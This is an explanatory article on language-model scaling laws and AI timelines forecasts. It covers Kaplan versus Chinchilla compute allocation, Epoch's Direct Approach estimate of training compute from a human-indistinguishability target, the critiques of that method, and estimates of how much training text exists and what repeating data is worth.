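Nardo wrote about these questions in September 2022, during a six-hour paid work trial for Epoch AI. The post starts with a dataset of language models published between January 2018 and August 2022, 45 of which had figures for both parameters and training data. Nardo fitted trends to them, then calculated how parameters and training data would have grown if developers had divided the same compute between the two optimally under each scaling law.

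| | Compute, growth per year | Parameters, growth per year | Data, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual trend | 6.8 times | 3.0 times | 2.3 times |
| Kaplan advice | 6.8 times | 4.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Chinchilla advice | 6.8 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |

The models' size grew roughly as C^0.57, where C is training compute. That exponent is between Kaplan's 0.73 and Chinchilla's 0.5 or so. Nardo found this surprising because the Kaplan law had been widely accepted, but the trend starts two years before that law was published and mixes leading models with ordinary ones. It is weak evidence of how closely the largest developers followed Kaplan's advice after 2020, when many of them kept training on about 300 billion tokens as their models grew.

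The actual trend makes the Kaplan comparison look less relevant. If developers had continued along it to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, they would have used 3.8 times the necessary compute by the published constants, or 1.5 times by the refitted ones, compared with 51 and 16 times under the Kaplan law. At 6 × 10^30 FLOP, the trend's figures are 24 and 3. A performance-anchored forecaster who expected the trend to continue should therefore make a much smaller correction than one who had assumed the Kaplan law.

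Nardo also estimates that about $9 million of the $12 million training run for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, was wasted. That calculation uses 585 billion training tokens, but Google trained PaLM on 780 billion. Correcting the token count hardly changes the result, but using the refitted constants reduces the waste from about three quarters of the compute to a little over 40%.

Forecasts that extrapolated parameter counts needed a larger change. In 2021, Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón had projected the growth of model size, partly because Kaplan and colleagues had found that size mattered so much for performance. Nardo expected developers to switch to the Chinchilla advice from April 2022, which would cause a sudden drop in size followed by slower growth. On Nardo's trend lines, size falls to about a third of its previous level, and the typical model reaches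 Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters in 2033 instead of 2030.

### Earlier or later dates

Nardo gives several reasons why the Chinchilla result should change forecasts, and not all of them support earlier dates. The most straightforward is that existing models used their training compute inefficiently, so developers could improve them immediately, without bigger budgets or new algorithms. This is also Kokotajlo's argument, and it supports earlier dates.

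Nardo's answer for Bio Anchors depends on which biological quantity the forecaster uses. If a transformative model needs as many parameters as the brain has synapses, the forecast date moves later, because model size now grows more slowly. Cotra's date also moves later in this case, although she doesn't extrapolate model sizes. If the model instead needs a certain amount of data, the date moves earlier, because data now grows faster.

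Neither of Nardo's data anchors helps much in choosing a date. The first, a person's lifetime of words, is 3.65 billion tokens, and GPT-3 had already trained on about 80 times that. The second, 1.46 × 10^14 tokens, assumes that human ancestors heard 100,000 words a day for two million years. On Nardo's trend lines, developers who follow the Chinchilla law reach that amount in 2027 instead of 2030, if they can find that much data. Nardo was more confident that developers following the new law would run out of text sooner.

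Nardo also expected AI to learn skills with plentiful training data before skills with little. Developers can generate endless elementary mathematics problems, for example, but not endless high-school biology questions. Nardo worried that AI would master research on making AI more capable before research on making it safe, because the literature on capabilities is many times larger.

The most disputed argument was that the revision left more room for algorithms to improve. Under the Kaplan law, language models seemed to be limited mainly by their size, and the brain gives no reason to think they could manage with fewer parameters, because it has far more than any of them. Under the Chinchilla law, a shortage of data is a larger part of the problem, and the brain shows that learning from much less data is possible. Nardo concluded that developers were likely to find algorithms that use data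 better, which would bring transformative AI closer.

Felix Hofstätter, a commenter, thought the same fact might push the date back, because progress that depends on new ideas about learning from data is less predictable than progress that depends on buying more compute. Nardo replied with an analogy. If a friend reaches the halfway point of a marathon in an hour and a half, and you then learn that her shoelaces were untied, you should expect her to finish sooner than you had thought, because she did well despite the handicap and will probably fix it.

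Two other commenters criticized the analogy. Paradiddle pointed out that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, but nobody knew how to make language models learn as efficiently as people, and research programmes can stall for long periods for lack of a crucial insight. Matt Goldenberg noted that the Chinchilla result was evidence that large improvements existed, but it also left one fewer to find, so its effect on a person's expectations depends on how many they thought there were beforehand.

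Jacob Cannell was much more pessimistic. He took the same inefficiency as clear evidence that the language models of 2022 wouldn't scale to human-level AI, because people reach higher performance with orders of magnitude less data. Later progress counts against the strongest version of that view. According to Astral Codex Ten, scaling laws have mostly held, the improvement in AI since 2020 has come from more compute, and algorithms have also improved faster than Cotra assumed.

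Faster progress in algorithms fits Nardo's prediction, but it doesn't make the argument for it any stronger. The brain was just as efficient with data before 2022, and researchers already knew that language models read far more text than people do. Of the eight arguments in the post, Nardo was least confident in this one. The argument also conflicts with the claim that brains are undertrained, which assumes that people and language models learn equally well from the same data. A forecaster could therefore use either argument, but not both, to justify an earlier date.

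## How does the Direct Approach get a compute estimate from the 2022 law?

A performance-anchored forecast needs a target loss, and nobody has observed the loss of a transformative model. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch proposed a method for calculating the target, which they called the Direct Approach. The target is the loss at which an expert could read several scientific papers' worth of text and still be unable to tell whether a model or a person wrote it. The Chinchilla law then gives the least compute needed to train a model to this loss.

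The Direct Approach's central inputs give a compute estimate of about 10^35 FLOP with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, and about 3 × 10^32 FLOP with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted.

### Loss as evidence of authorship

The loss of a language model on human text has two parts:

loss = entropy of human text + divergence of the model from human text

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra loss from errors in the model's probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu take the Chinchilla law's irreducible loss, E, as the entropy, and its reducible loss, R = L − E, as the divergence in nats per token.

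The divergence also determines how quickly a reader can tell whether a person or the model wrote a text. Suppose an ideal judge knows exactly how likely each is to write any token. If a person would write the next token with a probability of 3% and the model with a probability of 1%, seeing that token triples the odds that a person is writing. The judge adds the logarithm of each token's person-to-model probability ratio to a running total. On human text, this total grows by an average of R per token, though some tokens can lower it.

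The judge starts at even odds and stops on becoming 90% sure either way, which means odds of nine to one, or a total of ln 9 = 2.20. One verdict in ten will be wrong, so on average the final total favours the truth by 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. A theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald says that this average equals the average gain per token times the average number of tokens read. For a confidence level γ, the expected number of tokens is therefore

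K = (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / R

which is 1.76/R at 90% confidence. Barnett and Besiroglu write the result in a longer form that gives the same number.

Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats according to the published constants, so an ideal judge would need only about seven tokens to recognise its text as machine-written. Halving the reducible loss would double the number of tokens needed.

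The formula relies on some approximations. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't drift and that one very long sample represents all the others. Training loss measures the divergence on human text, but a judge reading the model's text gathers evidence at a somewhat different rate. In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, an essay explaining the method, Liu (2024) treats the two rates as equal once the model is close to human.

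### Slower judges and longer texts

No person knows these probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence a human judge gets from each token by a slowdown factor, s, which means the judge needs s times as many tokens. They use the term "k-performance" for the average amount of a model's output that a human judge needs to see. In their example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster. Most games end sooner, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

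For a model to pass as human over k tokens, its reducible loss must be no more than

R = 1.76 × s / k

Members of the Epoch team supplied guesses for both inputs, and Barnett and Besiroglu averaged them.

| Input | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor | 9.85 | 53 | 289 |
| Text length, in tokens | 3,129 | 21,000 | 141,714 |

The medians can be calculated from the other two columns because both distributions are lognormal. Epoch AI puts the average scientific paper at 5,600 tokens, so the median text is almost four papers long. Epoch AI chose papers because it expects AI to be transformative if it can produce work indistinguishable from real science.

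The central target is 1.76 × 53 / 21,000, or about 0.0045 nats per token. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 55 times higher.

### From the target loss to compute

The remaining step uses the compute-optimal split between parameters and data, in which the best model size is proportional to the constant G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

(Barnett and Besiroglu print G without its outer exponent. With the published constants, the slip would make the model only 11% too small.)

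Under the compute-optimal division, the size and data penalties shrink at the same rate, so their sum is a single power of compute. With the published constants,

R = 1,070 × C^(−0.154)

Liu gets the same expression. Solving for compute gives

C = 6 × (A(α+β)/(βR))^(1/α) × (B(α+β)/(αR))^(1/β)

For R = 0.0045, the best model has 4 × 10^15 parameters and trains on 4.6 × 10^18 tokens, whether or not that much text exists. Training it takes 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP, about 200 billion times Chinchilla's training compute. The model is about 13 times larger than Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model, although the calculation uses no information about the brain.

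Compute scales as R^(−6.5), because 1/α + 1/β = 6.5. A text twice as long therefore takes about 90 times the compute, and a text ten times as long takes about three million times as much. The requirement also rises about 90-fold if the judge needs half as many tokens. Each row of the table below changes the inputs shown and keeps all others at their medians.

| Inputs | Published constants (FLOP) | Refitted constants (FLOP) |
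|---|---|---|
| Medians | 1.1 × 10^35 | 2.8 × 10^32 |
| Slowdown 9.85 | 7 × 10^39 | 4 × 10^36 |
| Slowdown 289 | 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 3,129 tokens | 4 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^27 |
| 141,714 tokens | 3 × 10^40 | 1 × 10^37 |
| Slowdown 289 and 3,129 tokens | 7 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Slowdown 9.85 and 141,714 tokens | 2 × 10^45 | 2 × 10^41 |

If the two inputs are independent, the published constants give a 15th-to-85th percentile range of about 10^28 to 10^42 FLOP. The middle 95% spans about 27 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Bio Anchors for a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude, so their own forecast is no more precise. They argue that experiments could narrow their range, which is harder for a comparison with the brain.

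### How slow are human judges?

Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would earn rewards for speed and for judging correctly about 90% of the time. Researchers would then compare the number of words they read with the number an ideal judge would need.

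Liu points out that calculating what an ideal judge would do requires the probability that a person would write a given phrase, which nobody can calculate if the phrase never appears in the sample of human text. Liu suggests having volunteers distinguish between two language models instead, because both models' probabilities are known.

Liu also makes a rough estimate from a public game called "Human or Not?", which ran in early 2023. Players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot, then guessed which it was. They were right 60–70% of the time after reading 30 to 50 tokens by Liu's count, which corresponds to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. The published Chinchilla law gives GPT-4, one of the models behind the bots, a reducible loss of about 0.14 nats, so Liu puts the slowdown at a factor of 5 to 14.

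Liu's slowdown estimate is far below Epoch's median of 53, which makes the target much harder to reach. At the middle of Liu's range, the central estimate rises from 10^35 to about 2 × 10^40 FLOP. However, the players were untrained, they could ask questions, and several models ran the bots. Companies also tune chatbots in ways that make their writing less like ordinary human text. If the bots' text diverged from human text by more than 0.14 nats per token, the true slowdown is larger than Liu's estimate.

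Liu's stopping rule uses odds of ten to one and makes no allowance for wrong verdicts. This replaces 1.76 in the formula with 2.30, which lowers the central compute estimate by a factor of about six.

### Why the estimate is an upper bound

Copying people so well that an expert can't tell the difference is one way to do their work, but probably not the easiest. A Go program can beat every human player while making moves that no human would make. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat their result as an upper bound on the compute needed, which they call soft because it assumes that the scaling law holds and the inputs are right.

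Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as deep-learning models that predict text remain the dominant approach. Its interactive version of the forecast corrects for this overestimate by reducing each value's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of the original. That would reduce a requirement of 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^32. The correction is a judgement about how inefficient imitation is, and no experiment supports the fraction used.

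The bound also depends on how good the judge is. A less perceptive judge has a larger slowdown factor, which lowers the compute estimate. With a slowdown of 289, the estimate falls to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, but a model that gets past such a judge might still make scientific mistakes that a better reader would catch. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for judges with special tools and unlimited time. With those judges, it is much safer to infer competence from indistinguishable text, but their lower slowdown factors would raise the bound.

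### Allowing for the absence of transformative AI

The distribution puts some probability on amounts of compute that developers had already used. About 7% of it lies below 10^25 FLOP, if the published constants are exact and the two inputs are independent. No training run with that much compute had produced transformative AI, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to move that probability elsewhere.

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that transformative AI arrives at random, at a rate that rises as a power of the compute in the largest training runs. Each year without it then lowers the probability of low compute requirements, and lowers it most for the lowest. Deleting everything below 10^25 FLOP from the distribution would instead imply no chance of success at that level and a substantial chance just above it. Most people who saw a run of 10^25 FLOP fall well short would also become more doubtful about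 2 × 10^25.

Epoch AI's version sets the power at 0.3 and assumes eight years of training at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. In this model, if the requirement were 10^25 FLOP, developers training at that scale would expect success about once a year. The update reduces the weight on that requirement to roughly 22% of its original value. A requirement of 10^27 FLOP keeps 68% of its weight, and one of 10^30 keeps 95%.

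Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the power, which sets how far the update spreads. This choice has little effect on the upper half of the distribution. The sequence of training runs also stops in 2023, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model used almost four times the compute of the last run in it.

### Why the method needs the Chinchilla law

The Direct Approach couldn't have used the Kaplan law, because that law has no term for irreducible loss and so gives no way to separate out a model's divergence from human text. Treating the whole loss as divergence would mean assuming that human writing is perfectly predictable, and a model would then need about 10^45 parameters to reach a divergence of 0.0045 nats.

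Taking the entropy from another source doesn't help. If human text has an entropy of 1.69 nats per token, as in the published Chinchilla law, the Kaplan formula reaches the target with about 85 billion parameters and unlimited data. That is about half the size of GPT-3, which couldn't pass for a scientist over four papers. The figure is only illustrative, but any formula that predicts a loss below the entropy of the text will give a similarly absurd result.

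One can still use the Chinchilla formula for loss to estimate how much compute a developer would need to reach the target if they divided compute between model size and training data as Kaplan advised.

| Constants | Best division | Nardo's Kaplan formula | Kaplan exponents, starting from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.1 × 10^35 | 5 × 10^47 | 5 × 10^46 |
| Refitted | 2.8 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^38 |

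For a fixed performance, changing how compute is divided between parameters and tokens reduces the compute needed by 12 or 13 orders of magnitude with the published constants, and by 6 or 7 with the refitted ones. In the most extreme case, the model has more than 10^29 parameters and trains on only a few trillionths as many tokens. No developer would have followed the advice that far, so no one will see a reduction this large in practice.

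The exact ratio of training tokens to parameters matters much less. With the published constants, reaching the central target takes the least compute at about 1,100 tokens per parameter, but a developer who kept to 20 would need only 3.4 times as much.

### What the refit changes

The refitted constants lower the central estimate by a factor of 400. Rounding accounts for a small part of this reduction. Using the unrounded values of α and β from the Chinchilla paper's source file lowers the original estimate from 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP to 5.8 × 10^34 FLOP.

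Two differences between the fits each account for roughly half of the change, measured in orders of magnitude. First, the refit puts more of the loss down to the text's own unpredictability, with E at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The total loss predicted for Chinchilla is nearly the same, 1.94 nats with the published constants and 1.97 with the refitted ones, so the refit leaves only 0.16 nats of reducible loss. That has to fall by a factor of 35 to reach the target, instead of 55. Second, reducible loss falls faster with compute under the refitted law, so the compute needed to reach a reducible loss of R grows as R^(−5.6) instead of R^(−6.5).

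Besiroglu and colleagues didn't publish a new upper bound with the refit. Epoch AI's interactive forecast still lists the original constants, and its change log ends in March 2024, a month before the refit appeared. (It also gives A as 306 instead of 406, which would lower the central estimate by a factor of 2.3 if the same error is in the code.)

In *Now this is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, replaced the constants in a copy of Epoch's notebook. The median compute requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, and the median arrival date moved from 2054 to 2044. The group cautions that these aren't updated forecasts, because the notebook differs from Epoch's interactive model and probably uses other inputs. The drop in the compute requirement, about two orders of magnitude, is close to the 2.6 orders of magnitude in the central case.

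The same post lists a fit that includes the five outlying training runs Besiroglu and colleagues dropped. This fit, with β = 0.45 and E = 1.89, lowers the central case further, to about 10^31 FLOP, but its standard error for B is almost five times B. Besiroglu and colleagues had good reason to leave those runs out, but 5 runs out of 245 can change the estimate by more than a factor of ten.

Measuring the slowdown factor from a real model would reduce the effect of the refit. Under the refitted law, GPT-4's reducible loss is about 0.08 nats instead of 0.14, so the results of the chat game would imply a slowdown of 3 to 8. At the middle of that range, the compute estimate is about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the estimate from Liu's slowdown and the published constants.

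### Small changes in the exponents

The exponents α and β determine how many more parameters and tokens are needed to shrink each penalty. Cutting the data penalty tenfold takes 10^(1/β) times as much data, which is about 3,700 times at β = 0.28 and 540 times at β = 0.366. The target is so far below any current model's reducible loss that these differences compound into several orders of magnitude.

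Epoch AI's interactive forecast gives both exponents a standard deviation of 0.05. In the middle column below, one exponent changes by that amount while A and B stay fixed. In the last column, A or B also changes so that the law still predicts the same loss for Chinchilla. Both columns otherwise use the published constants and the central target.

| Change | A and B unchanged (FLOP) | Chinchilla's loss unchanged (FLOP) |
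|---|---|---|
| α raised to 0.39 | 1 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^34 |
| α lowered to 0.29 | 5 × 10^37 | 7 × 10^35 |
| β raised to 0.33 | 2 × 10^32 | 1 × 10^34 |
| β lowered to 0.23 | 1 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^36 |

The last column is more realistic. Raising β without changing B would cut Chinchilla's data penalty to a quarter, which is inconsistent with the 2022 training runs. In a real fit the constants change together, and the refit's B is five times larger partly because its β is higher. Epoch AI lists a separate spread for each constant, so if its simulation draws them independently, it includes many laws that fit the evidence badly. Even so, a change of 0.05 in β alone can move the estimate by an order of magnitude or more.

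The irreducible loss, E, is also uncertain, with a standard error in the refit of 0.03 nats, almost seven times the target divergence of 0.0045. If the true entropy of human text is even 0.01 nats below the fitted E, a model that follows the law will always diverge from human text by at least 0.01 nats, and no amount of compute will reach the target. Liu notes that the published E equals about 0.54 bits per character, while other estimates for English cluster around 0.8. Most of those estimates are upper bounds, and the conversion depends heavily on how a program divides the text into tokens, so the comparison can't show whether the published E is accurate.

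### Objections to the method

Nuño Sempere found the approach elegant and recommended publishing it, but his *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* questions several assumptions. The law has four adjustable constants besides E, and researchers also chose its shape, so it might fit past training runs without predicting future ones. The refit supports his concern, since two sets of constants that give nearly the same result for Chinchilla give results that differ 400-fold for the target. The central estimate is also about ten trillion times the compute of the largest runs used in the fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits could differ by a factor of more than 100 at just 300 times the largest budget.

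He also dislikes the slowdown factor. A judge who consistently takes too little from each piece of evidence could notice this and start updating faster. The objection is sound for that kind of judge, who with a slowdown of 53 wouldn't claim to be 90% sure until the evidence was overwhelming. But Barnett and Besiroglu offer another interpretation, in which the judge notices only a fraction of the clues and weighs those correctly. Someone who misses 52 clues out of 53 can't correct for that by giving more weight to the one they notice. The calculation is the same under both interpretations, but the second seems closer to how people read.

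Sempere suggests that people also misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way. These errors slow a judge down, but they also make the verdicts less reliable than the judge believes, and the slowdown factor doesn't capture this loss of reliability.

His objection to the stopping rule concerns models whose output is perfect apart from an occasional giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. Suppose a model's text is flawless except for one blunder in every 10,000 tokens, and each blunder provides 46 nats of evidence. The average is 0.0046 nats per token, almost exactly the central target. By the formula, an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens, but the judge would actually need about 10,000. An ordinary reader would also notice the blunder at once, so the slowdown of 53 wouldn't apply. An average divergence can therefore be misleading in both directions, depending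 on whether the model's faults are frequent and subtle or rare and obvious.

Sempere was less sure about the assumption that language is ergodic, and wondered whether it holds for texts that contain new scientific discoveries. On the whole, he considered the assumptions reasonable approximations. He wished Barnett and Besiroglu had stated more prominently that they were making a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

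### Internet text and scientific work

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to general text, most of it from the internet, while the Direct Approach applies it to scientific papers. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the constants are specific to one kind of model and one dataset, but they argue that similar power laws appear in many other kinds of data. Epoch AI says its guesses for the inputs take the mismatch into account. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget analysis on GitHub code and another collection of web text, and again found that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion. But this supports only the way the law divides compute between parameters and data. The Direct Approach also depends on how fast the loss falls and where it levels off, and these could be quite different for scientific papers.

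A commenter on Barnett's announcement of the method raised a related problem. Developers have probably already trained their models on most of the scientific papers they can get. If they add more and more text unrelated to science, the average loss could keep falling while the models get no better at research. The Chinchilla law has no term for data quality, so the loss it predicts would fall whether or not the models were making real progress towards the target.

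Writing a paper is also only part of doing research. Barnett answers that a truly high-quality paper, with no fraud or statistical tricks, must come from a process that carried out all the essential steps. That is reasonable if the judge can check the experiments. But a judge who sees only the text may be unable to tell real results from plausible inventions, and the mathematics applies only to the text.

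### Barnett's own estimate

When Barnett announced the method, he said it had persuaded him that about 10^40 FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound. His central estimate was between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He got these figures by judging how long a passage Chinchilla could write coherently, using that to infer a slowdown factor, and extending the curve to the length of a scientific paper.

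Another critic later objected that the model's distribution peaked around ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4 because the model assumed that developers would train transformative AI mainly by imitating people. The critic considered imitation very inefficient and expected developers to find a better method. Barnett replied that the distribution wasn't his overall view. His own distribution was centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. He had shifted it a few orders of magnitude below the model's because the model's output is an upper bound.

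Barnett's figure is close to the 2.8 × 10^32 FLOP that the refitted constants give, but only by coincidence. He was allowing for alternatives to imitation that need less compute, whereas the refit corrects the estimate of how much compute imitation itself needs. Someone who accepts both corrections in full would subtract about three orders of magnitude from the refitted estimate and get about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI's five-sevenths rule, applied to the same estimate, gives about 2 × 10^30. Liu's lower slowdown factor would raise either figure by several orders of magnitude.

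## Is there enough data to train at the estimated scale?

The Direct Approach's central case needs 4.6 × 10^18 training tokens with the published constants. Epoch estimated in 2024 that all the public human text worth training on comes to about 3 × 10^14 tokens.

Before the Chinchilla revision, the supply of text looked like a minor problem. Under the Kaplan advice, scaling GPT-3 up to Cotra's central figure of 3 × 10^14 parameters would take only about 4.7 trillion tokens, about a third of what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same model needs 6 quadrillion, so developers might run out of text long before money for compute.

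| Estimate | Training tokens or data points | Multiple of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized model, Kaplan advice | 4.7 × 10^12 | 0.02 |
| Brain-sized model, Bio Anchors formula | 6.5 × 10^14 | 2.2 |
| Brain-sized model, 20 tokens per parameter | 6 × 10^15 | 20 |
| Direct Approach, refitted constants | 2.3 × 10^16 | 76 |
| Direct Approach, published constants | 4.6 × 10^18 | 15,000 |

A reader of Cotra's 2022 update gave the Bio Anchors median as 22 trillion data points, about a thirtieth of what the formula gives. The lower figure fits the report's published short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP, which works out to 31 trillion data points at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and 32 seconds per data point. So there is plenty of text if the published median better reflects Cotra's view, but not quite enough if the formula does.

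The comparison with text only makes sense for models that learn mainly by predicting text, as in the Direct Approach and the "GPT-N" anchor that Cotra added in 2022. With the medium horizon, each data point lasts 8.8 hours. Six quadrillion of them add up to about 6 trillion years of experience, or about 750 years for every person alive today. Developers would have to simulate nearly all of it, or find shorter tasks that teach the same skills.

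### Estimates of the stock

Nardo took an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text from nostalgebraist's July 2022 blog post "chinchilla's wild implications" and calculated when training sets would reach that size. The date was May 2025 on the trend from before the Chinchilla study, or December 2023 if developers switched to the new ratio. Nardo assumed that once training sets reached that limit, all further growth in compute would go into parameters. Between those dates, models would therefore grow faster under the Chinchilla law than on the old trend, the reverse of the law's usual effect.

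Besiroglu and colleagues point out that nostalgebraist's post relied on the badly fitted constants. Those constants give too early a date for text running out, because under them the optimal number of tokens per parameter keeps rising as compute grows. A compute-optimal run uses 300 trillion tokens at about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP with the published constants and at 3.9 × 10^28 FLOP with the refitted ones. Compute was growing 6.8-fold a year on Nardo's trend, so the faulty fit puts the date almost a year and a half too early.

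The first version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a separate estimate for Epoch, put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use all of it by 2024. It assumed that high-quality data was about half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers.

The early forecasts were roughly right about how much data developers would need, but they underestimated how much was available. Epoch estimates that Google's PaLM 2 and two other models were each trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens, already more than nostalgebraist's estimate of 3.2 trillion. In 2024 DBRX reportedly used 12 trillion and Llama 3 used 15 trillion, both more than Epoch's first estimate of 10 trillion. Developers had found that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful than curated collections, could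 also work better.

Villalobos and colleagues (2024) revised their estimate of the stock of text to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Including filtered web data raised the estimate about fivefold, and allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

The calculation starts from Google's index, estimated at around 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, the indexed web holds roughly 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. An estimated 10–40% of this would be good enough for training after duplicates are removed, leaving about 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens. Allowing for repetition raises the figure to about 300 trillion. Multiplying that by four because developers can train on the same text four times would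 count repetition twice.

Villalobos and colleagues' median date for using the entire stock of data is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The training run that does so would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Even a large error in the estimated stock wouldn't move the date much, because training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while Villalobos and colleagues expect the web to grow by 0–10% a year. A stock ten times larger would last about 2.6 years longer.

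Overtraining, or using more than the optimal number of tokens per parameter, would exhaust the stock of training data sooner. If the largest models used five times the optimal number, the stock would run out in 2027. At 100 times, it would have run out in 2025, but the largest Llama 3 model used only about twice the optimal number.

Chai and Xiong wrote in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (September 2026) that developers increasingly repeat data in pretraining. More repetition would be expected as text gets scarcer, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the whole stock, because developers also have reason to repeat their best text while plenty of mediocre text remains.

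### Performance targets under a data cap

In the Chinchilla law, the penalty for limited data is B/D^β, and no number of extra parameters reduces it. With 300 trillion tokens, it is

410.7 / (3 × 10^14)^0.28 = 0.036 nats with the published constants

2,085 / (3 × 10^14)^0.366 = 0.011 nats with the refitted constants

With the unrounded published exponent, the first figure is 0.031. The Direct Approach's target is a total reducible loss of about 0.0045 nats. Both penalties are larger than that, so under this law a model trained on the existing stock of data can't reach the target, however large it is. The central judge would recognise even an infinitely large model's writing after about 2,600 tokens on average with the published constants, or 8,800 with the refitted ones, compared with the target of 21,000.

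A moderate shortage of data is much easier to overcome. The table shows how much compute a developer needs to reach a fixed loss with only part of the optimal amount of data, as a multiple of the minimum compute needed to reach that loss. The multiples are the same for every target loss.

| Share of the optimal data | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
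| A quarter | 3.1 times | 4.3 times |
| A sixth | 17 times | 75 times |
| A tenth | Impossible | Impossible |

A developer who lacks half the data can make up for it by training a larger model with little extra compute. With even less data, the compute needed rises steeply and then becomes infinite. For the central target, it becomes infinite at about 5 × 10^17 tokens with the published constants and 3.2 × 10^15 with the refitted ones.

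The refitted minimum is almost the same as the Epoch team's estimate of 3.1 × 10^15 tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach. The target is just possible at the top of the team's interval, 5.2 × 10^15 tokens. Reaching it with that much text would take about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, about six times the refitted central estimate, and all of the text would have to be as useful as the text in the Chinchilla experiments.

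The same limit can be expressed in compute. With 300 trillion tokens, no model, however large, could get below the loss of a compute-optimal run of about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP with the published constants, or 2.2 × 10^30 FLOP with the refitted ones. Villalobos and colleagues did a similar calculation with the Chinchilla law and found that making models larger after the text runs out gains the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal training before performance plateaus.

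### Size targets under a data cap

If an estimate fixes the model's size, a cap on training data seems to reduce the compute needed. Training a language model with 3 × 10^14 parameters on 300 trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10^29 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute it would take at 20 tokens per parameter. But its reducible loss would be about twice as high, whichever constants one uses.

Whether that is good news depends on why the forecaster fixed the model's size. If size itself makes a model transformative, the shortage of text hardly matters. But the Chinchilla revision raised the Bio Anchors estimate because a model of that size seemed to need more data. A forecaster who accepts that reasoning can't settle for a twentieth of the data because no more exists. For this forecaster, the cap on data makes the model impossible to train, just as it makes the Direct Approach's target unreachable. Bio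 Anchors can't represent this, since it sets no limit on the supply of data.

Nardo's model has such a limit, but it treats text as free up to 3.2 trillion tokens and unobtainable after that. Nardo acknowledges that the cost would really rise gradually, and that developers would respond by choosing larger models and less data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At that rate, writing 6 quadrillion tokens would take almost 70 years.

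### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much repeating training data can make up for a limited supply. They trained over 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters for up to 1,500 epochs (passes through the data). Their largest model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

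They extended the Chinchilla law by replacing D with an effective amount of data, D′. If U is the number of different tokens and r is the number of repeats after the first pass, then

D′ = U + U × r* × (1 − e^(−r/r*))

where r* is about 15. Four epochs are worth 3.7 times as much fresh text as one, and sixteen epochs are worth about 10.5 times as much. The compute still rises fourfold or sixteenfold, because the model has to process each repeated token in full. However many epochs the developer adds, D′ never exceeds 16 × U.

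With 100 trillion unique tokens, near the middle of Epoch's range, endless repetition would be equivalent to training on at most 1.6 × 10^15 fresh tokens. That is half the minimum for the Direct Approach under the refitted law. Repeating 200 trillion tokens, the top of the range, would just reach that minimum, but only with infinitely many epochs and parameters. Even this is too optimistic, because Muennighoff and colleagues also found that when data is limited, extra parameters lose value faster than repeated text does.

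Later experiments are less encouraging. Chai and Xiong compared each run that repeated its text with two others, one trained on the same text once and one trained on fresh text throughout. A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones at four or five epochs for runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs for runs with 300.

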